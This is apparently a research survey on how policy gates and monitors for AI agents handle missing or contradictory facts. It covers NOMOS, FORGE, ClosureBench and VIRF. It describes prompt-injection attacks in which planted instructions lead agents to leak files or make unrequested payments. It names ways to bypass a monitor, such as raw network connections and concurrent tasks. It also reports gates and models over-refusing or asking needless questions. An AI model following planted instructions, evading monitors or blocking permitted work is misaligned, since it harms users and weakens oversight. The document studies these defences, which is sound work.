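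Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016), in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, object to assigning a probability of zero to facts missing from a database. Programs that build these databases from web pages discard any fact whose estimated probability is below some threshold, so a missing fact often means only that the evidence was weak. In NELL, one such database, 99% of the stored facts had a probability above 0.91. Storing every fact is impossible because a table of the probability that each pair of people are siblings would alone take 196 exabytes for a population of seven billion.

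Their alternative gives each unrecorded fact a probability between zero and a bound λ. A natural choice for λ is the threshold below which facts were discarded. A query then has a probability interval instead of a single probability. If the query contains no "not", its probability is lowest when every unrecorded fact has probability zero and highest when every one has probability λ.

For the payment agent, suppose that:

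- the recorded facts are certain, and `owns(acme,birch)` is not among them
- the sanctions list is complete
- acme, birch and delta are the only companies, and only companies can have owners
- λ is 0.1

Acme can then control delta in two ways, by owning part of it directly or by owning part of birch. If these have probabilities a and b, the probability of a violation is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This is 0 when a and b are both 0, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 when both are 0.1, so the query's interval is [0, 0.19]. Declaring delta's shareholder list complete sets a to 0 and narrows the interval to [0, 0.1]. Declaring birch's list complete as well narrows it to [0, 0], which corresponds to the verdict "refuted".

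In tests on part of NELL, Ceylan and colleagues found that the closed reading gave probability zero to statements they knew to be true, such as the statement that the actor Pattinson worked for the director Hardwicke. Under the open reading, with λ at 0.3, the upper limit on that statement's probability was 0.51. The limit was 0.82 for the weaker statement that he worked for some director. The open reading thus correctly ranks the weaker statement higher, while the closed reading gives both the same probability.

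The upper limit becomes less useful as the number of possible facts grows. Suppose there are 100 more companies that don't appear in the records. Each gives acme another possible route to delta through two unrecorded stakes, with a probability of up to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Even without counting longer chains, the upper limit rises from 0.19 to about 0.70. With 1,000 more companies it exceeds 0.9999, although nobody has learned anything new about acme or delta.

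Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019) report in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* that upper limits close to 1 are typical in practice. To lower them, they cap the average probability of a relation, using statistics such as the share of the population who are scientists. In an example with 500 people, the upper limit on the probability that any scientist lives in Springfield falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.96 if at most 5% of people are scientists and 0.5% live in Springfield. For Los Angeles, where up to half of the people live, it stays almost exactly 1. Capping the average also gives little protection to a particular supplier, because the upper limit is calculated by putting the allowed probability wherever it raises that limit most.

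Ceylan and colleagues show that queries without "not" or recursion are no harder to compute under the open reading than under the closed one. Some queries with "not" take polynomial time under the closed reading but become NP-complete under the open one, because raising the probability of an unrecorded fact can either raise or lower the result. Their method assumes a fixed, finite set of things. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) removes that limit by giving further facts ever smaller probabilities, so that the sum of the probabilities stays finite.

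The assumptions behind the interval are questionable for sanctions. A threshold of 0.1 limits only the facts that the extraction program considered, and that program may never have read the filing that mentions acme. Hidden stakes are also unlikely to be independent, since a company that conceals one holding probably conceals others.

### Records that contradict each other

Records can be contradictory as well as incomplete. Suppose a registry extract lists acme as an owner of birch, but a letter from birch's lawyers denies it, and a clerk enters both `owns(acme,birch)` and `-owns(acme,birch)`. No completion can make both true, so, as with any contradiction in classical logic, every possible violation is both entailed and refuted, even for suppliers unrelated to acme.

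Alglave and Cousot avoid this by looking separately for a derivation of a claim and a derivation of its negation, an approach that goes back to the logicians Belnap and Dunn. If delta has a clean screening report on file, the payment agent's records give an example of each result:

| Claim | Claim derivable? | Negation derivable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sanctioned(acme)` | yes | no | justified only |
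| `sanctioned(delta)` | no | yes | refuted only |
| `owns(acme,birch)` | yes | yes | both |
| `owns(acme,delta)` | no | no | neither |

The contradiction about birch no longer affects unrelated suppliers. But `violation(delta,i7)` depends on a disputed fact, and its status is still "justified only" because it follows from the registry extract and no rule derives its negation. An auditor would notice the dispute only by checking the status of each fact in the proof tree.

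"Neither" also doesn't mean quite the same as "unknown". The claim about Iocaste would be "neither", because no rule derives it without considering cases, yet it is true in every completion.

A record can be misleading without contradicting anything. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft and records that the draft is ready, and then she edits a required field. The old result is still true of the old draft and still in the agent's context, but it is no longer a reason to submit the form. Alglave and Cousot therefore require current evidence and authority for the proposed action, as well as a derivation, before an agent relies on a claim. The payment agent would need to scrutinize a registry extract from last year in the same way.

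### Asking instead of refusing

An agent either sends a payment or doesn't, so a gate with three verdicts still needs a rule for what to do when the verdict is "unknown". If it allows unknown cases, delta gets paid, as it would under the closed-world assumption. If it blocks them, honest suppliers with incomplete files go unpaid. One could therefore object that "unknown" only leaves the decision to whoever has to act.

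A theorem by Alglave and Cousot supports part of this objection. They call a gate sound if it accepts an action only when every possible world that fits its observations passes the checks. The best sound gate accepts every acceptable case if and only if worlds that produce the same observations always require the same decision. When acme's stake is missing from the records, the records are the same whether or not acme owns birch, but the payment is forbidden only if it does. No gate that relies only on those records can decide correctly in both cases, and a sound one has to withhold the payment.

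The theorem also suggests getting an observation that tells the two worlds apart, such as Birch's shareholder register. The agent then has a third option, which is to request the register and hold the payment until it arrives. To use this option, it needs to know whether the gate stopped the payment because of a violation or because of missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent would have no reason to ask, since the failed query already counts as a "no". De Giacomo and Levesque show in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* that getting information at the right time can reduce open-world reasoning to closed-world reasoning. In the example, once the company has the register and declares it complete, the ordinary violation query is enough.

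Asking takes time and money, and an agent that asks about everything would be little use. *The XII Planner*, by Weld, Golden and Etzioni, describes a planning program that uses local closed-world reasoning to avoid gathering information it already has. The probability interval can also help an agent decide whether to ask. If a breach would cost the company $1 million, an upper limit of 0.19 on its probability puts the expected loss at up to $190,000, so a $50 registry extract is clearly worth buying. Alglave and Cousot prove that choosing the fewest sources that would settle every case is NP-complete, but a company with access to five registries can try all 32 combinations.

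The reply fails when nobody can get the answer. If birch is registered in a country that keeps shareholders secret, the verdict will stay "unknown" however long the agent waits. The company then has to decide whether to pay suppliers whose owners it can't trace. It would be better to settle that in the written policy than to leave it to the clerk who receives the query.

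## Experiments: written policies turned into rules and enforced on agents

The theorems in the previous sections assume a finished rule base, but most companies start with a policy document. The document's sentences must become rules before anyone can run a violation query. Several research groups now use language models for this and have tested the resulting rules on agents in simulated workplaces.

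### Compiling a policy document

NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues built at the company Corners, compiles a policy document into a gate. It works in four passes:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes candidate rules for the clauses, and does so five times over.
3. A program repairs or rejects candidates that could not work, then keeps those that most of the five rounds produced.
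4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it.

The rules are simpler than the payment agent's. Each names one or more tools and a single condition, and none is recursive. The conditions come from a fixed list that a person prepares, along with ordinary code to evaluate each one. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for updating flights while `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The model may only complete the phrase "block when", because an earlier version let it phrase rules freely and it sometimes wrote rules that blocked exactly the cases the policy allowed. At run time, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the user has agreed.

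Many of the candidate rules could not have worked. For example, the policy for a simulated online shop requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their user ID. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get started. NOMOS finds such deadlocks by comparing the tools that a rule blocks with the tools that could satisfy its condition, and it unblocks any tool on both lists.

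| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total, out of all candidates | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

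After the program merged duplicates and dropped unstable candidates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. To find out what the checks contributed, Yu and colleagues compiled a separate batch of candidates with all the checks switched off. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work.

The problem persisted when Yu and colleagues used a larger, frontier model for the translation. Six of its 91 candidate rules for the airline simulation read an argument that the tool didn't have. Another required authentication, but the simulation has no tool for that, so the rule would have blocked every call.

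These checks take little computation because they only compare lists of names, but they examine each rule separately. Two rules can each pass and still deadlock if one blocks the tool that the other depends on. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

### Rules that run but say the wrong thing

A rule can also misstate the policy even when it has no structural defects. In a simulated phone company, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

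Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. The replay needs no further calls to a language model, but it can only expose rules that refuse too much. It can't detect a missing rule, because a missing rule refuses nothing.

VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, uses a proof instead. A language model writes the policy as Python code, and a verifier tries to prove that each function satisfies a formal contract. If the proof fails, the system uses the counterexample to revise the code and tries again. A successful proof covers all inputs, including those absent from recorded conversations. But the contract can misstate the policy, just as a rule can. A language model also converts the agent's data into the function's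 arguments at run time, so a correct function may receive wrong inputs. Another system, ToolGuard, tests its code on examples of compliance and violation generated by a language model, so the tests cover only those examples.

Palumbo and colleagues also tried using a language model as a judge, and their results show how this method can fail. Their translator linked every requirement in the airline policy to at least one Datalog rule. A model then described each rule in English without seeing the original sentence, so that the system could compare the description with the original. Finally, the translator revised the rules until they matched the judge's verdict on every decision recorded from ten practice tasks, except where the judge had mislabelled a decision.

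They repeated the whole process five times and ran each translation five times on each of three new tasks. The policy they wrote by hand succeeded in all 15 runs, while the translations succeeded in 15, 15, 14, 13 and 10. Seven of the eight failures occurred on one task, where the gate refused a cancellation that the policy allowed. The main mistake was to require an approved reason for every cancellation, when the policy requires one only if the customer relies on travel insurance.

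The judge missed this because the practice recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and it labeled all three as violations. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched those labels exactly. The judge and the translator also used the same underlying model, so they could easily misread the policy in the same way. A useful test set therefore needs examples of each action the policy permits, as well as examples of actions it forbids.

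### Violations before and after the gate

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the gate.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed a record | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
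| Calls that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Runs that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because counting them with the gate's own rules would have been circular. Neither change in task completion was statistically significant, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed on the same task two, three or four times in a row.

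The confirmation rule, which requires the customer to say "yes", accounted for 61% of the gate's 226 refusals on the airline tasks and 84% of its 208 refusals on the retail tasks. The results therefore depend heavily on how strictly one reads that rule. On the lenient reading mentioned earlier, which lets a single "yes" cover several announced changes, the gate lowers the violation rate from 36.8% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 13.6% to 5.3% on the retail tasks. These are still large reductions, but they start from lower violation rates than on the strict reading.

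It is also unclear from the airline figures whether the gate made the agent better or only less active. With the gate, the agent changed a third as many records. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the number of changes fell even more sharply, from 413 to 28, while task completion rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. With only 28 changes, at least 89 of the 117 successful runs (out of 250) involved no change to any record. In those runs, the right outcome was to leave the database alone, so a gate that blocked every change would have done no harm. The retail result is better evidence that the gate is selective, because the agent made almost as many changes as before while its violations fell from 188 to 40.

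Hand-written rules can produce similar results. Yu and colleagues report that the four hand-written gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Their own agent completed 42.8% of runs under 16 rules they wrote by hand, compared with 47.6% under the compiled rules. Compiling mainly saves an engineer's time, though somebody still has to prepare the list of conditions.

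PolicyGuard turns the policy into checklists, and a language model reads the whole conversation before each change to decide whether to allow it. Yu and colleagues rebuilt this design and found no significant difference in task completion from their gate. But the conversations took 74% longer on average, and the verifier made 347 additional model calls over 250 conversations. When they replaced the verifier with a smaller local model, the agent completed 16% of tasks on all five attempts, against 32% with the gate. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing product, and nobody outside Corners can rerun their side of it because the company has not released the code, though they have published the compiled rules and the hand-written rules used for counting.

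### How FORGE decides on an action

A NOMOS rule tests one condition at a time, but some prohibitions depend on the whole history that led the agent to propose an action. Suppose an agent summarises documents and emails the summaries. Emailing an outsider is harmless if the agent has read only public documents, but dangerous if it has read both a confidential file and a document from a stranger, who may have planted instructions to leak the file.

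Palumbo and colleagues developed FORGE, a monitor that records this history and reasons about it in Datalog. Most of them are at universities, but one works for Langroid, which makes one of the agent frameworks FORGE supports, and another has moved to NVIDIA. FORGE handles each action as follows.

1. While the agent works, software around it records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in an event graph. An edge connects an event to any later event that may depend on it. A language model's reply depends on every message in the history that the model received, whether or not a given message made a difference.
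2. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor holds it until the graph includes everything that led up to it.
3. The monitor converts the action, the identity and roles of the user behind it, and the relevant part of the graph into facts.
4. A Datalog engine derives everything that follows from those facts and the policy's rules.
5. If a denial follows, the monitor blocks the action and gives the agent an explanation. If no denial follows but a permission does, it releases the action. If neither follows, it applies a default that the operator has chosen.

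In the notation of the payment agent, the rules and facts for the email example look like this:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends(E,F), tainted(F).
secret(E)  :- sensitive(E).
secret(E)  :- depends(E,F), secret(F).
deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).

untrusted(doc).      sensitive(file).     external_send(mail).
depends(mail,doc).   depends(mail,file).
```

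The second and fourth rules are recursive, like the rule for `controls`. The email is tainted because it depends on the stranger's document and secret because it depends on the confidential file, so the engine derives `deny(mail)`. The rules don't use the document's wording, so an attacker can't get past them by phrasing the planted instructions more persuasively.

The direction of the edges also lets a policy require steps in a certain order. In one case study, a coding agent may not publish its code until a security scanner has passed every recent edit. A scan counts for an edit only if it depends on that edit, so the agent can't satisfy the policy by scanning first and editing afterwards.

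The monitor guarantees that an action never takes effect if the policy derives a denial for it. This holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts describe events accurately, and a flawed policy can still allow actions it should forbid. Palumbo and colleagues name some ways the two conditions can fail. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses the libraries that FORGE watches. If a function starts several tasks at once, those tasks may send messages before the graph includes them, so the monitor may decide from an incomplete history. Extra edges in the graph can make FORGE block harmless actions, and missing edges can keep it from finding a reason to block.

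### The trials of FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in several simulated settings. All the agents compared on AgentDojo used one of that benchmark's own defences, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Test | Runs per condition | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions to leak a secret file | 5 | 5 leaks | 0 leaks |
| Drug-safety research that needs approval for data access | 15 | 40 unapproved accesses | 0 |
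| Airline tasks | 600 | 74.7% completed | 81.5% completed |
| Retail tasks | 1,368 | 86.3% completed | 87.4% completed |
| AgentDojo, with attacks | 4,745 | 14.1% of attacks succeeded | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, without attacks | 485 | 83.7% completed | 62.5% completed |

Having only five runs matters less here because the monitor blocks the email by rule, whatever the model decides. Five would be far too few to estimate how often a model resists an attack. The more informative result is that the agent leaked the file in all five runs without FORGE, even though its instructions prohibited this. In the drug-safety test, when the agents were refused, they applied for approval and tried again. They answered the research question correctly in all 15 runs.

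The airline and retail tests used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which are much stronger than the model Yu and colleagues used. Their gate also refused fewer calls per run. FORGE refused 93 calls in 600 airline runs, while NOMOS refused 226 in 250, although the two sets of rules differ. GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks rose the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini's fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. A gate will therefore probably help less on such tasks as models get better at following a written policy, unless somebody is actively trying to mislead them.

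### What blocking costs

FORGE protected agents on AgentDojo, but it also lowered their task completion rate by 21 percentage points when no attack was present, a loss of about 103 runs. It refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 runs, and the agents completed the task in only 36 of those 151. The other 115 failures are enough to account for the loss, though some refusals may have stopped the agent's own mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues found no comparable loss on the customer-service tasks.

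The share of ordinary tasks that agents complete depends heavily on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to enforce a stricter policy, which forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% under the more permissive policy, but the agents completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The more permissive policy checks where each argument of an action came from, so an agent that has read an untrusted document can still email an address that the user supplied.

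It also depends on the kind of work. Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS on the same benchmark, which divides its tasks among four simulated workplaces.

| Workplace | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
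| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Office chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main rule requires the user to have named the person, account or web address that the agent wants to act on. Banking customers usually name the payee or have paid them before, so the rule seldom blocks legitimate requests. In an office chat, a typical request is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. To do this, the agent has to open a link that it found in a message, but a planted instruction would have it do the same. Both actions break the rule, so enforcing it blocks most of the legitimate work along with the attacks.

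AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, already knowing the benchmark's attacks. They argue that general rules about who named the target are not tailored to particular attacks, but concede that this argument is weaker for the three workplaces other than banking. A better test would be to have an independent team write the policies without seeing the attacks.

### A block rate without a measure of useful work

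A high block rate is hard to interpret without measuring how much legitimate work gets through. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated a policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar, a language for access rules. All three work for Sondera, which publishes the software that enforces the rules on agents.

The policy had 88 rules and came from an earlier project by Hong and colleagues, who had drafted it with the help of a language model and hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues used a language model to write the Cedar policies, then tested them with Cedar's tools for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model judged whether the Cedar policies matched the written policy. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a set of simulated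 tasks with medical records, and counted the runs in which the Cedar policies would have blocked an action.

Hong and colleagues found no violations of their 23 rules in the runs that used their checks, but the Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 such runs on ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their translation covers more of the policy. That probably explains part of the difference, since 65 of the 88 rules had no hand-coded check. But many of the tasks only involve looking things up. Across the three versions of the system that they compared, the agent tried to write to a record in 259 ordinary runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 253 of them (98%), almost as many as a gate that refused every write would have blocked.

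The log of which rules fired also suggests over-blocking. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing. If nobody could confirm during a recorded run, the second rule would have blocked every write in it, however appropriate. Yu and colleagues had this problem with their first banking policy, which required a separate confirmation that AgentDojo's single-instruction tasks can't supply. They noticed that ordinary tasks were failing and rewrote the clause. Mondl and colleagues did not measure task completion, so their experiment could not detect such a failure.

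There is also some evidence against wider coverage. When the agent used the benchmark's original tools, Hong and colleagues counted 39.0% of ordinary runs as unsafe, but the Cedar rules blocked only 30.3%. If both figures describe the same 300 runs, the Cedar rules let through at least 26 that broke one of the 23 hand-coded rules. About a third of all rule firings came from restrictions that a language model had copied from the earlier project's software rather than from the policy text.

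Replaying old runs can't settle this, because the agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. A live test would show how many tasks the agent can still complete. Clinicians could also review a sample of the blocked writes and decide which the policy was meant to stop. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often.

### Compliance with the rules and compliance with the policy

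All these experiments measure whether agents obey the encoded clauses, which may differ from what the policy's author meant. A test based on the same reading of the policy as the encoding can easily miss the difference.

This happened with the rule on basic-economy flights. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights but allows a customer to upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, because the agent uses the same tool for both. Yu and colleagues checked the gate's refusals against their hand-written rules, but those rules contained the same mistake, so all 228 airline refusals appeared correct. The researchers found the error only after a language model reviewed a sample of refusals against the full policy and they checked its objections. The error had also slightly inflated the original violation count, since ten of the 234 airline violations were cabin changes that broke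 no other encoded clause.

Yu and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge a sample of 160 calls. It agreed with the hand-written rules only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were model errors that could be confirmed from the records, and 43 depended on how one reads the confirmation clause. Three were real violations that the hand-written rules had missed, and one remained unresolved. When Yu and colleagues added two rules to cover the missed violations and recounted, the shop's violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

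A gate can also enforce a clause exactly as written and still allow an action that the clause's author would presumably have wanted to stop. The banking policy permits payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In eight of 288 attacked runs, planted instructions led the agent to pay somebody from that history, and the gate let the payment through. The user hadn't asked for these payments, but the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks because the money didn't go to the attacker.

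Other clauses are never turned into rules. NOMOS produced candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. Task scores may not reveal these gaps, because they depend mainly on the final state of the database. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail runs without FORGE in which the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

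Both customer-service policies also tell the agent to make only one tool call at a time. Palumbo and colleagues wrote dozens of rules for each policy but did not encode this one, and the benchmark doesn't score it. On the airline tasks, agents broke it in 34.5% of their tool-using turns without FORGE and 34.0% with FORGE.

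## Experiments: how models and planners treat missing information

A gate treats missing facts the way its programmer built it to. A language model that reads the records itself can treat missing facts incorrectly, even when its instructions specify how to treat them.

### One scenario under three instructions

In ClosureBench, the benchmark by Belardinelli and colleagues used in the earlier deployment example, a model must label a target statement "true", "false" or "unknown". The benchmark has 320 scenarios across eight settings, including hospital access, procurement and finance controls. Each scenario appears under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, for a total of 960 instances.

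A program computes the correct answer as follows.

1. Apply the rules to the positive facts until nothing new follows. If the target is among the results, the answer is "true".
2. Otherwise, if the facts explicitly deny the target, the answer is "false".
3. Otherwise, the target is missing and the instruction decides. The answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under the local version, it is "false" if the prompt lists the target's predicate as complete and "unknown" if it doesn't.

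In the notation of the payment agent, the deployment example has one rule and one fact:

```
may_deploy(S) :- passed_unit_tests(S), has_deployment_approval(S).

passed_unit_tests(service_f).
```

The target is `may_deploy(service_f)`. The rule doesn't apply because there is no record of approval, and no fact negates the target, so the answer comes from step 3.

| Instruction | Predicates listed as complete | Correct answer |
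|---|---|---|
| Open world | none | unknown |
| Closed world | all five in the scenario | false |
| Local closed world | `has_deployment_approval`, `may_deploy` | false |

Step 3 considers only the target's own predicate. Suppose the prompt listed approvals as complete but not `may_deploy`. Service F would have no approval, but the benchmark's answer would still be "unknown", because the service might have permission on grounds the rules omit. Under the three-verdict scheme described earlier, the answer would be "refuted", because that scheme assumes the rules fully define the predicates in their conclusions. Either convention is reasonable, but a policy has to state which one it uses.

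In 128 of the scenarios, the facts and rules settle the target, so the answer is the same under all three instructions. It changes in the other 192. A program that always answers "unknown" when the target is missing gets 70% of all instances right without getting all three variants of any of those 192 scenarios right. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore count a scenario as correct only if the model answers all three variants correctly. (They also report a second simple program with 90% and 0% on these two measures, which can't be right. Ten per cent of 960 instances is 96 errors, and these could spoil at most 96 of the 192 scenarios.)

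### Models that leave closed questions open

Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. The last two columns of the table cover local closed-world instances with a missing target.

| Model | All instances | Changing scenarios, all three variants right | Predicate complete, answer "false" | Predicate open, answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |
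| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |

Most of the problem is not visible in the overall scores. Llama 4 Scout scored 71.18%, barely better than the program that ignores the instruction. Mistral Medium made about 42 mistakes in each run of 960 instances, and about 41 of them were local closed-world cases in which it should have answered "false". The prompt listed the complete predicates and included the rule that a missing statement about one of them is false even if no fact denies it.

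Three of the models that made these mistakes never made the opposite mistake of treating an open predicate as closed. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made both kinds. For a sanctions list, wrongly treating the predicate as closed is more dangerous, because it clears a supplier that nobody has checked.

Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear and that language models can follow such instructions. It was not the newest model in the test, so general progress may not be enough to remove the errors in every model. The experiment included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so users of those models would have to run the test on them. Sampling settings also matter. When Belardinelli and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the changing scenarios fell from 77.43% to 61.11%.

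### Asking when the records already settle the matter

The benchmark has three extensions that more closely resemble an agent's work. In the first, the model must approve a true target, deny a false one and request information about an unknown one. When a target should have been denied because it was missing from a complete list, Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases. Mistral Small did so in 39% and Llama 4 Scout in 46%, while Maverick never did.

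Asking an unnecessary question is usually safer than approving an action without justification. But if the approvals list is complete, the person asked can only repeat what the list already shows, and a company that gets many such questions may start answering them without checking.

The second extension splits the evidence between a source that is complete for certain predicates and another that may have gaps. DeepSeek V4 Flash never closed an open predicate in the basic test, but here it treated absence from the incomplete source as a "no" in 30% of the relevant cases. A model that handles missing facts cautiously with one source may therefore not do so with two. An agent faces this problem when it consults both a company's own approvals and an outside ownership registry.

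The third extension is a conversation in which the facts stay the same but the list of complete predicates changes. The list starts empty, then includes every predicate, and then only some. If the target's predicate is still on the shorter list, the answer should stay "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these cases, Mistral Small in 79%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%.

The scenarios all came from templates, so the models never had to interpret the varied wording of real policies. The prompts also state exactly which predicates are complete, information that few companies have written down, and no agent used a tool or took an action. The error rates therefore may not hold for a working agent. Once the facts are in symbolic form, a short program can carry out the three steps without error, so a designer doesn't need to leave those steps to a language model.

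### A robotics argument against Prolog

Some designers of symbolic checkers reject the closed-world assumption. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VIRF, which checks a household robot's plans against an ontology written in the web language OWL 2. A language model proposes a series of actions. The checker simulates them one at a time, and after each one a reasoner checks for anything that fits the definition of a dangerous situation, such as a running microwave that contains metal.

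If it finds a danger, it sends the planner a report that names the step, the rule and the facts responsible. In one example, the planner proposes heating soup in a metal pot. After receiving the report, the planner pours the soup into a glass bowl and heats it there instead.

Wu and colleagues give three reasons for not using Prolog:

- It makes the closed-world assumption, so if a sensor fails to report that a container holds a flammable liquid, Prolog concludes that the contents are not flammable.
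- It finds only the dangers that somebody wrote a query for, while an ontology can recognise any situation that fits a definition.
- It may never finish.

The second and third reasons are weak. A rule for `unsafe` is also a definition, and an engine that works forwards will find every recorded situation that fits it, including combinations the author never imagined, and Datalog always finishes. The first reason is more serious, and Wu and colleagues make a related point about planning languages. If the records don't show whether a stove works, a closed-world checker rejects a plan to cook on it, while an open-world checker can ask the user.

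### How VIRF tells "safe" from "unknown"

VIRF's main loop carries out a plan judged safe, sends one judged unsafe back to the planner, and asks the user when the verdict is "unknown". Under the open-world assumption, a verdict of "safe" should require a proof that no dangerous situation arises.

The detailed verification algorithm doesn't require that proof. It returns "unsafe" if an action's preconditions fail or the reasoner derives a danger, and otherwise it returns "safe". It never returns "unknown", so it applies negation as failure to the final verdict. If a sensor misses the flammable liquid, the reasoner derives no danger and the algorithm approves the plan, which is the error that Wu and colleagues attribute to Prolog. They acknowledge elsewhere that the checker would miss the hazard if a chemical bottle were overlooked.

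Most of the examples of "unknown" depend on a record that contains the word. The vision model that describes each object may enter "unknown" as its material, and one rule marks a running microwave as dangerous if an object inside has that value. If the material is missing from the records, the rule doesn't apply. A Prolog program could use the same rule and could also test directly whether an object has no recorded material.

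Wu and colleagues tested how VIRF handled bad information by altering three scenarios. They gave a plate contradictory materials, set a spray bottle's contents to "unknown", and removed a knife that the robot needed to slice a tomato. VIRF avoided a hazardous plan every time. But none of these changes silently removed the fact that made a situation dangerous, so the test doesn't cover the case of the missing flammable liquid.

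### Open predicates in a logic program

A logic program can avoid the error if its author states which predicates are complete. ClosureBench already combines definite clauses with such a list. For the flammable liquid, two rules are enough:

```
unsafe(C)  :- near_flame(C), flammable(C).
suspect(C) :- near_flame(C), not -flammable(C).
```

The first rule requires a record that the contents are flammable, while the second applies unless there is a record that they are not. The verdict is "unsafe" if the first rule applies, "unknown" if only the second does, and "safe" if neither does. A bottle near a flame with no record of its contents is therefore "unknown", and the robot should ask. If somebody reads the label and records `-flammable(bottle)`, the verdict becomes "safe".

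These rules leave `flammable` open but treat `near_flame` as complete. If the camera misses the bottle itself, both rules fail and the program wrongly reports no danger. An ontology would have the same problem, because no reasoner can check an object it has no record of. But whoever wrote the logic program at least had to decide that the camera's list of objects is reliable, and a reviewer can challenge that decision.

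Wu and colleagues are right that plain Prolog is unsafe if the programmer forgets to account for missing facts. OWL 2 can also reason by cases and infer that unnamed things exist, which Datalog can't. But their published hand-written safety rules don't need either ability. Each rule describes a danger as a combination of positive conditions, such as a toaster that is on and contains a fork, and could be written as one or more Datalog rules. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their checker with a Datalog version.

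### VIRF's results in simulated kitchens

The main trial used 210 tasks in 28 simulated kitchens, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner.

| Method | Final plans with an unsafe action | Tasks with all goals met | Unsafe tasks not refused | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Planner with the safety rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
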